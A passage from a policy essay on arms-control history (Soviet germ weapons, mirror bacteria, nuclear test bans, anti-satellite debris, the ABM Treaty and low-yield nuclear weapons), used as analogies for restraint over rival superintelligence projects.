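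Under American pressure, Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention, and that it had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they stayed in their posts. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let Britain and the United States visit its military laboratories, but negotiations over the visits failed between 1993 and 1996. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew the admission, and it now maintains that all the Soviet work was defensive.

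The convention formally survived, although the Soviet Union, one of its most powerful parties, had been secretly violating it since it came into force. When Britain and the United States learned of the violations, they pressed Moscow to stop, and neither resumed making germ weapons. In the repeated RAND game, by contrast, a country that detects cheating abandons restraint permanently. The low military value of germ weapons may explain the difference, since Britain and the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't need germ weapons to respond. A country that discovered a rival's secret superintelligence project might not feel able to show the same restraint.

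Regis calls Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union and others went on making the weapons. Tucker considers this too harsh and thinks many more countries would have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept its own. Nobody can check that claim, but American restraint plausibly influenced countries that were poorer and less ambitious than the Soviet Union.

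### Verification talks in 2026

The revelations about the Soviet programme led governments to negotiate a verification protocol in the 1990s, but George W. Bush's administration rejected it in 2001. Parties to the convention are still discussing how to strengthen it, and a working group met in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the group in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The convention also has no permanent body to assess new science.

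*UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) quotes Guterres warning of "a catastrophe from which the world never recovers". He describes the danger much as Nixon did, but his account of what is changing is closer to Ovchinnikov's. He said AI and biotechnology are making the means of developing biological weapons easier to obtain and increasing the weapons' destructive potential. Either change could make the weapons more attractive to somebody. Governments accepted the treaty without inspections because the weapons seemed useless, so it is badly prepared for renewed interest in them.

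### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have since called for restraint over mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things generally use only one form of each of their basic molecules. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators evolved to deal with ordinary bacteria, so they might fail to stop it.

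In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned of these risks in the journal *Science*. They were concerned about mirror bacteria that could sustain and reproduce themselves, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which records a later workshop on the subject. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist and co-author of the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that if such bacteria accidentally got out of control, the result "could be devastating for the entire world". Crops and wildlife would be vulnerable along with people. The danger is more fully shared than in any earlier case in this history, because whoever made the organism would have no obvious way to avoid it.

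The scientists also concluded that better containment would not be enough. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post that appeared with the warning, summarises their advice as never to create mirror bacteria, even in a highly secure laboratory, because no security is perfect. Some of the people who signed had once worked towards creating mirror life. They had assumed it would be harmless because it would hardly interact with ordinary organisms, but they came to believe it was dangerous.

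Agreement so far is informal. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and that the scientists behind the warning know of nobody pursuing it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some projects had public money from the European Union, the United States or China as recently as 2019. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, was still recommending that scientists and funders negotiate a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which might prepare the way for government rules.

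It is harder to agree on which earlier steps to forbid. Individual mirror molecules are not alive, and some may make useful medicines because they seem to last longer in the body. But progress with them, together with separate efforts to build an ordinary cell from scratch, could eventually make a mirror cell possible. Experts whom Ireland cites expect that to take another 10 to 30 years. The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that continued progress could lower the cost and enable a wider range of people to try. Restraint may mean giving up more if it has to cover research that doctors and drug companies want.

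Proposed safeguards do not seem to have weakened the case for restraint. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that mirror life may now be detectable. Detection could help people notice an escape or catch somebody breaking a ban, but it would not contain the organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, advises the American government to work on legislation and treaties now because they take a long time. It treats countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies", which suggests that RAND's team does not consider them a substitute for prevention.

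This restraint has been easy to keep so far, since no government has announced a military use for mirror bacteria and nobody is close to making them. It also looks unusually hard for one country to protect itself from them while others remain exposed. A vaccine might protect a country's people from an ordinary germ, but protection against mirror bacteria would have to cover its farms and forests as well.

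## Nuclear fallout, satellite debris and missile defence

In the 1950s the fallout from nuclear tests drifted over every country, much as an escaped mirror bacterium might spread. But weapons scientists learned to contain the fallout by exploding their bombs deep underground. In 1963 governments banned only the tests whose fallout could escape.

### Castle Bravo and the milk teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The yield was 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, while its designers had expected about 6 megatons. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which broke up and supplied extra fuel. The designers had assumed this isotope would take almost no part in the reaction.

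Fallout landed on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and on 28 American servicemen at a weather station. The team that had fired the bomb had to shelter in a bunker until the radiation outside dropped. A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, was outside the declared danger zone, but all 23 of its crew fell ill and the radio operator died that September. The designers had believed they could control the danger, but they were wrong because they had made a mistake in nuclear physics.

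A month later Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing, and Japanese campaigners eventually collected more than 30 million signatures against nuclear weapons. People far from any test site also had reason to worry. Fallout contains strontium-90, a radioactive metal that the body treats like calcium. It settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and ends up in children's bones and teeth. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, collected about 300,000 milk teeth by post. Children born in 1963 had roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

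This was a shared danger in the strict sense, since each country's tests contaminated the other's milk. But the harm was slow, individual deaths were hard to trace to fallout, and governments tolerated it for years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. More tests took place in 1962 than in any other year, although the St Louis scientists had published their first results by then.

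### Why underground tests stayed legal

President John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree with Khrushchev on inspections. Seismologists could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites on Soviet soil. Khrushchev offered no more than three. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in less than two weeks.

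The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Elsewhere, it forbids them only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that carries them out. The parties thus gave up only the tests that harmed their neighbours. In the preamble, they state their wish to "put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances".

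Verification could also explain why the treaty left out underground tests. Aircraft and ground stations could detect debris from a test in the air, so the fallout that made such tests harmful also made cheating easy to discover. Convenience seems to have mattered too, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept the treaty only if underground testing went on vigorously, and Kennedy promised that it would. A complete ban would have slowed the development of new warheads.

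Public tallies of nuclear tests show how little the treaty reduced their number.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1962 | Tests from 1963 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | about 300 | about 730 |
| **Soviet Union** | about 220 | about 495 |
| **Britain** | 23 | 22 |

Together the three countries averaged about 30 tests a year up to 1962 and more than 40 a year, almost all underground, over the next three decades. They never again matched the 1962 total of more than 170, and underground explosions were usually smaller. But the treaty did not stop the arms race, and it weakened the campaign against testing by removing the complaint that had drawn most of its supporters.

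The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which moved tests underground, made people safer. Strontium-90 in the teeth of American children fell by about half within five years, even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the air until 1974 and 1980. Underground tests still sometimes leaked. Debris from a Soviet test in 1965 reached Japan, and an American test in Nevada called Baneberry released a radioactive cloud in 1970. Neither release led a government to give up underground testing. Once the danger was mostly under control, the parties dealt with the rest through complaints and better engineering.

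### Nuclear testing in 2026

A treaty banning all nuclear explosions followed in 1996, after the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the treaty has 188 signatures but is not in force, because nine states that must ratify it have not done so. The major powers have nevertheless observed a moratorium on testing since the 1990s, and only North Korea has openly tested this century.

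That moratorium is now in doubt. In late 2025 President Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Later statements from his administration did not settle whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Trump also accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

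The most specific American charge is that China carried out a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association, data from the treaty's monitoring system and other seismic networks are inconclusive. Short-notice inspections could help settle the matter, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada, with the stated aim of improving detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

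Fallout plays almost no part in this dispute, since any new tests would presumably take place underground. The moratorium has lasted because the large powers have data from hundreds of past explosions, can simulate new ones on computers, and would rather not encourage other countries to start testing. It is threatened by the suspicion that rivals are cheating at yields too low to detect. The same verification problem kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty.

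### Debris in orbit

The United States also discovered that a nuclear explosion in space could damage its own satellites. On 9 July 1962 it exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The electrical pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Electrons from the explosion became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and formed a radiation belt, which disabled at least six satellites over the following months. These satellites included the American communications satellite Telstar, launched the day after the explosion, and Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite.

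The 1963 treaty banned further tests of this kind, but from 1964 to 1975 the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed missiles on Johnston Island, near the site of the explosion, ready to destroy Soviet satellites. Using one could have crippled American satellites as well. The Air Force evidently thought the missiles were worth keeping in reserve despite this risk, as the armies of the Second World War did with gas.

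Later anti-satellite weapons destroyed their targets by collision. They produced no radiation, but each collision left a cloud of fragments moving fast enough to wreck any spacecraft they hit. How long the fragments stay in orbit depends mainly on altitude. In the lowest orbits, thin air drags them down within weeks or months, but above about 800 kilometres they can stay up for decades or longer.

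| Test | Approximate altitude | Fragments tracked |
|---|---|---|
| **China, January 2007** | 860 km | more than 3,000 |
| **United States, February 2008** | 250 km | about 175 |
| **India, March 2019** | 280 km | about 130 |
| **Russia, November 2021** | 480 km | more than 1,500 |

The United States and India chose targets at low altitude and said most of the debris would soon burn up. The low altitude gave them partial control over the danger, though the Indian test still threw some fragments above the International Space Station. The Russian test forced the station's seven astronauts, two of them Russian, to take shelter in their spacecraft.

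In April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. The resolution is not binding, but several dozen countries have since made the pledge, most of which had never had such a weapon.

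The American pledge rules out very little beyond tests that create debris. A country that has made it may still jam a satellite's signals, dazzle its sensors with a laser, hack its controls or send another satellite to grab it. It may also test a missile's aim by firing at an empty point in space, and it may keep its missiles and use them in a war. The United States had proved in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite, so it had little to learn from another test. Russia and China objected, accurately, that the proposal left anti-satellite weapons in place, but the objection also suited them because they had made most of the debris.

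A broader ban would be difficult to write because many missile-defence interceptors can reach a satellite, and a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. Diplomats therefore had a practical reason to start with an act that everyone can see and almost everyone dislikes. But as with the 1963 test ban, governments gave up the method that harmed everyone and kept pursuing its military purpose.

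The danger is also not equally shared. The American company SpaceX alone has more than 10,000 satellites in its Starlink network, so the United States would lose far more than Russia if low orbits became unusable. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. If the American officials are right, Russia may be willing to damage its own satellites because the damage to the United States would be much greater.

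### A treaty to keep both sides vulnerable

Missile defence is only a partial parallel to fallout and satellite debris, because the United States and the Soviet Union were each trying to protect themselves from the other's missiles, not from the effects of their own weapons. But each held back partly because it could not escape the consequences of a nuclear war, and a working defence would have changed that for whichever side had it first.

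In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were dangerous. Kosygin replied that defending one's country was moral and attacking others was not. McNamara's argument was that a system that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a surprise strike on their bases, so its owner might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Seeing this, the other side would build more missiles, or fire early to avoid losing them.

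Soviet leaders came to accept this view, partly because they feared American technology. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, each country agreed to build no more than two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air or in space. It had no expiry date, but Finke notes that a party could withdraw if it disclosed the extraordinary events behind its decision.

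In its first decade the treaty restrained little beyond hopes of building a better defence, because neither side had given up one that worked. The American interceptors of the time carried nuclear warheads, and their explosions could have blinded the radars that guided them. The only American site became fully operational in 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day.

### Reagan's offer to share

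In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, Ronald Reagan revived the hope of a defence against nuclear missiles by asking American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. None of them was close to working, and in 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether beam weapons were feasible.

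SDI changed policy long before then. In 1985 the administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would allow it to develop and test space-based defences if they relied on new physical principles. Several of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty rejected this reading, and Congress refused to pay for tests that depended on it. The Soviet Union made limits on SDI a condition for cutting its own missiles.

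Reagan seems to have understood that a shield for one side would frighten the other. Within days of his speech he suggested that a future president could offer the technology to Moscow. He repeated the idea in a 1984 election debate, where his opponent, Walter Mondale, sharply objected to giving the Soviet Union such advanced technology. In July 1986 he proposed a version of it in a letter to Mikhail Gorbachev. Both sides would confine themselves to research and testing for five years. After that, a side that wanted to deploy defences would have to propose a plan for sharing their benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If the two sides could not agree within two years, either could deploy on six months' notice.

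Reagan and Gorbachev argued about SDI at Reykjavik in October 1986. Reagan compared it to the gas masks that countries had kept after banning poison gas in 1925. Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling machinery or dairy equipment. He said that sharing SDI would be "a second American revolution", and that revolutions did not happen often. Reagan insisted that he would give up the project if he thought its benefits would not be shared.

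Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons within ten years. The obstacle was SDI, a missile defence that did not exist and still does not in the form Reagan described. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for that decade, Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

Reagan's proposal to share missile defences is the closest precedent for a state offering its rival a technology that would make both safe, a move that Tan's model and the RAND game leave out. Reagan was probably sincere, since he made the offer in private as well as in public and many of his own officials disliked it. But Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt the offer even if he trusted Reagan. Reagan would be out of office before there was anything to share, and his successors could ignore the promise. Reagan's letter also allowed the United States to deploy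 alone if the talks on sharing failed. Soviet officials suspected that weapons able to destroy missiles from orbit might also attack satellites or ground targets.

An offer to share a solution to alignment would meet some of the same objections. A government that had spent years denying its rival advanced computer chips would invite Gorbachev's reply about the dairies. But the AI offer might be easier to make in one respect. The detailed design of a missile shield would help a rival defeat it, so the Pentagon had a strong reason to keep it secret. An alignment method would make the rival's own AI obedient, but would not necessarily help the rival attack anyone else's. It might still allow the rival to deploy its AI sooner, which would give the leading state a different reason for secrecy.

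Gorbachev eventually stopped making other agreements wait for a settlement on SDI. Soviet scientists had advised him that decoys and additional missiles would defeat a shield at much lower cost, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov publicly called it a "Maginot line in space". In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their medium-range missiles without settling the dispute over SDI. As the Soviet Union became less afraid that SDI would work, it could sign a treaty that had been impossible the year before.

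### The American withdrawal

In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint global defence against missiles. Officials discussed it for about a year, but nothing came of it, even though the Cold War was over and this time the offer came from Moscow. Interest in the United States shifted to defending against small attacks.

On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty hindered his government in developing protection against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue states", and he stressed that Russia was no longer an enemy. The danger was real, since North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998. But the defence was still a prototype. Its interceptor had hit the target in three of five tests, under conditions the testers had arranged in advance.

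Bush left the treaty to pursue a defence he expected to have in future. He could also have stayed in and tried to amend it, as his predecessor had. The treaty banned the development of mobile and space-based systems, so the Pentagon could not fully test them while the United States remained a party, which forced an early choice. An AI agreement that restricted research could create a similar problem if a state had to break the limit to find out whether its solution worked.

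Vladimir Putin called the US decision to leave the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Yet three weeks before the withdrawal, Putin and George W. Bush had signed a new treaty to reduce their countries' deployed warheads. The immediate collapse of arms control that some supporters of the ABM Treaty had predicted did not happen.

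Russia's stronger response took longer. In 2018 Putin presented a heavy missile, a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. That account is partly self-serving, since Soviet engineers had begun work on a forerunner of the glider in the 1980s. But they designed it to get past the defences Reagan was promising, which supports Putin's main point. Both countries continued programmes after the forecasts that had prompted them no longer held.

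### Golden Dome and the end of New START

In January 2025 Trump ordered a defence against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome, and its most ambitious part would be a fleet of interceptors in orbit that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) trace the idea to a 1961 Air Force project and find it more or less identical to Brilliant Pebbles, a design that came out of SDI. Although launches have become far cheaper since then, Lair and colleagues estimate that the fleet would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, and that the country would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit.

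The programme's aims have since narrowed. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, said it would prioritise attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would mainly connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, would use new technologies. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system meeting all of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

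Golden Dome's funding is uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but that in November 2026 the Senate committee responsible for defence spending criticised the Pentagon for relying on one-off funds and demanded an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director said its command system had passed several tests "with flying colors", though few details are public.

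Lamb and Grego (2026) note in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years. No system has yet proved able to intercept even one warhead in the conditions expected during a nuclear attack. They see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. Lair and colleagues add that both countries could easily develop effective countermeasures.

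Rivals may react to a defence they do not expect to work, because they cannot be sure it will fail and need years to prepare a response. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly described Golden Dome as deeply destabilising. Russian planners have to consider what the shield might be able to do by 2035, and whether an American president might overestimate it. The worried country in the RAND game reacts similarly to its rival's confidence.

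New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, so Golden Dome did not cause the expiry. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

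Negotiations on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In October the United States was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

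Missile defence will make those talks harder if they ever begin. Russia has long said it cannot accept limits on its missiles unless American defences are taken into account, and a country that expects its rival to have a shield will want more missiles to get through it. The United States has little reason to bargain away Golden Dome while its leaders think it may work.

### Accurate weapons with little fallout

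Nuclear weapons may now be losing some of the side effects that discourage their use. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argue that more accurate weapons can now destroy protected targets with much smaller explosions. The distance at which a bomb can crush a missile silo grows only with the cube root of its yield, so a weapon that lands twice as close needs only an eighth of the yield. By this rule, a 0.3-kiloton bomb has to land about eleven times closer than a 455-kiloton warhead to destroy the same silo.

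Smaller yields also make it easier to avoid fallout. Most local fallout is soil that the fireball sucks up and contaminates, so a bomb that explodes high enough to keep its fireball off the ground produces very little. At that height, a large warhead may be too far from a silo to destroy it with confidence. An accurate small warhead has a smaller fireball, so it can explode low enough to destroy the silo without the fireball touching the ground.

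In *The Nukes We Need* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2009), Lieber and Press used a Pentagon computer model to compare two American attacks on the roughly 20 long-range missile silos China then had. The model predicted three to four million deaths if high-yield warheads exploded at ground level, and fewer than 1,000 if low-yield weapons exploded in the air. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) applied the same approach to five protected sites in North Korea. High-yield weapons would kill two to three million people across the Korean peninsula, many of them in South Korea, an American ally. With low-yield weapons, most of the deaths would be close to the targets.

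Fallout over South Korea would be close to blowback because it would endanger the American troops who live there. Eliminating that fallout would give an American president one less reason not to use nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press regard this partly as an advantage. They argue that an enemy may doubt a threat to kill millions but believe a more limited one. Survey experiments have explored whether the public would accept such limited nuclear use.

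Critics doubt that the estimates describe a realistic war. In 2010 several analysts, including James Acton and Hans Kristensen, challenged the 2009 article in the same journal. Only aircraft could deliver the smallest American bombs, and the flight to silos deep inside China would take hours, during which China could fire its missiles. An attack on the silos would also leave missiles on trucks and submarines intact, and a single surviving missile could kill more people than the low-yield attack had spared. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States could not reliably destroy enough of China's forces to protect itself, and that trying would make escalation more likely.

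China has since built hundreds of new silos, so the figure of fewer than 1,000 deaths no longer applies to an attack on its whole force. Lieber and Press answer the more general objection by arguing that sensors are improving along with accuracy, which makes mobile missiles easier to find. Nobody outside the governments concerned can judge how much easier, and a president might not know until after an attack.

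The low death tolls also assume that each explosion would replace a larger one. If smaller weapons made a president more willing to start a nuclear war, total deaths could rise even if each weapon did less harm, as in Stafford and colleagues' model of risk compensation. The United States put a low-yield warhead on its submarines in about 2020 and has produced a more accurate version of its B61 bomb, whose lowest yield is about 0.3 kilotons. It justified the submarine warhead as a way to deter Russia from using small nuclear weapons first. No country has used either weapon in war, so there is no evidence yet of whether leaders would treat them differently from larger ones.

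## What the historical cases show side by side

No government has yet had to decide whether to use a low-fallout nuclear weapon in war, but in the eight cases below, governments had to decide what to do about a limit after engineers offered some control over a danger. Gas has two rows, because shells and masks protected soldiers in battle, while binary munitions protected the people who stored the weapon.

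| Case | Danger | Who bore it | Technology that promised control | Real or believed | Who had it | Other supports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balloon bombing** | Bombs that fell wherever the wind went | Mainly bystanders | Steerable airships | Real for the flight, believed for the bombs | Some great powers | Little military value, cost of an arms race | Lapse |
| **Mines** | Explosions long after laying | Civilians, neutral ships, the side that laid them | Mines that switch themselves off | Real but partial | Any state that adopted it | Humanitarian campaigns | Safety standard, later a ban by most states |
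| **Gas in battle** | Gas blown back | Troops on both sides | Shells and masks | Mostly real | All sides | Retaliation, stigma, awkwardness in use | Collapse in 1915, later survival on other supports |
| **Stored nerve gas** | Leaks and accidents | Owners and their neighbours | Binary munitions | Real until fired | Mainly the United States | Retaliation, stigma, end of the Cold War | Survival, then a complete ban |
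| **Germ weapons** | Epidemics | Potentially everyone | Non-contagious germs, genetic engineering | Partly real, partly hoped for | The Soviet Union, in secret | Low military value, nuclear deterrence | Secret violation |
| **Nuclear tests** | Fallout | Everyone | Underground testing | Real, with leaks | All three original parties | Public protest, easy detection | Narrowing |
| **Satellite debris** | Fragments in orbit | All satellite owners, unequally | Low targets, jamming, other methods without debris | Partly real | Several states | Easy detection | Narrowing, by pledge |
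| **Missile defence** | Retaliation neither side could escape | Both superpowers | Better interceptors | Believed | The United States | Cost, crude technology | Withdrawal |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Captain Crozier had expected a steerable balloon to confine destruction to places that mattered. However, the crew of the German Zeppelin that attacked the Belgian city of Liège in 1914 could steer the airship but not its bombs, which missed their target and killed nine civilians, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*.

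### How the limits ended or changed

The limit failed in three of the eight cases. The balloon ban lapsed, the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the germ weapons ban. For a rival, these failures differ mainly in how much warning they give. Everyone knew in 1899 when the balloon ban would expire, and Russia had six months' notice of the American withdrawal. The other parties to the germ weapons ban had no notice of the Soviet violation, and Britain and the United States learned the scale of the programme from a defector 17 years after the signing.

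In three more cases, governments kept a limit but changed what it covered. They narrowed the limits on nuclear tests and satellite debris to the acts that still harmed everyone, and they made self-destruct timers a safety standard for mines. The narrower limits were easier to police because other countries can detect fallout and debris from a distance, whereas a self-destruct timer is hidden inside the mine.

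Both gas cases ended in restraint, mainly because of retaliation and stigma, even though the weapon had become safer for its owner. The first case is mixed, because armies already using gas used far more of it once shells made it safer to deliver.

All three failures happened when one state, or a few, could control the danger or expected to be able to first. Where every side could control it, limits changed form or survived for other reasons, but no government gave up a working limit because of that control. This fits the models of one-sided confidence, since a technology available to every side gives none of them a lead. Binary munitions are the exception, as the United States built them openly and still agreed to a complete ban. Their only advantage was safer storage, which gives a state little reason to abandon a limit.

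The pattern in these eight cases is suggestive, though one of the three failures fits it loosely, since Soviet leaders seem to have wanted better germ weapons rather than safer ones.

### The ban on blinding lasers

A laser beam goes where its operator points it. Unlike gas or germs, it cannot spread back to the side that used it, so a ban on laser weapons has to rest on something other than shared danger. In 1995 the parties to the UN convention that covers landmines adopted a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Many armies could build such a weapon, but Scharre and Lamberth report that none had fielded one by 2022.

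Moral objection is part of the explanation, although Scharre and Lamberth admit it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him, which the law allows. Armies also lose very little under the ban, because they may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind a person temporarily, with much of the same effect on the battlefield.

The drafters banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but set no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre see this as a way to avoid having to predict how a technology will develop, which the delegates at The Hague had failed to do. The rule still applies if lasers become more powerful or more accurate. The drawback is that outsiders have to judge what a weapon is for, and a beam that dazzles at long range may cause permanent eye damage close up.

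The laser ban shows that states can restrain a weapon they fully control, but it is weak evidence that they would restrain one they badly wanted.

### Military value and clear rules

Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts at arms control from ancient India to the present. They add three practical conditions for success to military value and horribleness: few states need to agree, the rule is clear, and each side can check on the others. They also cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that an existing treaty makes later limits on a weapon easier unless new technology makes the weapon more useful. Lena Trabucco goes further in an essay for the Hoover Institution, arguing that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

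If a limit on a weapon rests on shared danger, it should weaken once the weapon becomes controllable, because a weapon that can be aimed is more valuable and seems less indiscriminate. Airships and missile defence fit this pattern well. Nerve gas fits if one accepts that binary munitions added little value.

Clarity gives a less obvious prediction. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking to each other, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. A rule that permits only the safe version of a weapon is a form of "some gas", so it ought to do badly. Scharre and Lamberth call the UN convention's rules on landmines and incendiary weapons a miserable failure. Yet the 1963 test ban, which permits some nuclear tests and forbids others, has lasted for more than sixty years. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complicated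 rules hold up better in peacetime, when armies are under less pressure to break them. It must also have helped that anyone with the right instruments could detect a test in the air.

With this many criteria, at least one will fit almost any outcome in hindsight, but predicting which will decide a case is much harder. The ABM Treaty had clear limits, only two parties, and satellites to check compliance, but it failed once American leaders worried about a third country.

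### Whether the armed forces want the weapon

Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, asks why some limits on warfare survived accidents and others did not. Britain and Germany began the war wanting to avoid using gas, bombing civilians and making submarine attacks without warning on merchant ships. Accidents occurred in all three areas. In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge and killed several Germans. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. When German aircraft bombed central London in August 1940, apparently by mistake, Britain responded by bombing Berlin.

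Legro argues that each armed service has settled beliefs about the right way to fight, and plays down incidents or seizes on them to suit those beliefs. The Royal Air Force had organised itself around bombing. The German army wanted fast armoured attacks, and gas would have clogged its supply lines and slowed its troops. His theory matches all seven outcomes he examines, while the common view that armies always press for escalation matches three. Seven outcomes from two countries in one war are a narrow base, and he developed the theory with these cases in view.

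If Legro is right, making a weapon safe for its user will end restraint only where a powerful military service already wants to use it. Gas was much safer to use by 1939 than in 1915, but it still suited neither army. Soviet germ weapons are harder to explain this way, since most senior officers had little use for them. Apparently, a small group with access to top leaders can overcome the indifference of a whole army.

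### Stigma that outlasts the danger

Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that neither fear of retaliation nor military uselessness fully explains why states have held back from using gas. One of their examples is American restraint in the Pacific, where gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers dug into caves. They add that fear of retaliation itself needs explaining, because governments also feared fire-bombing and submarine attacks but used them anyway.

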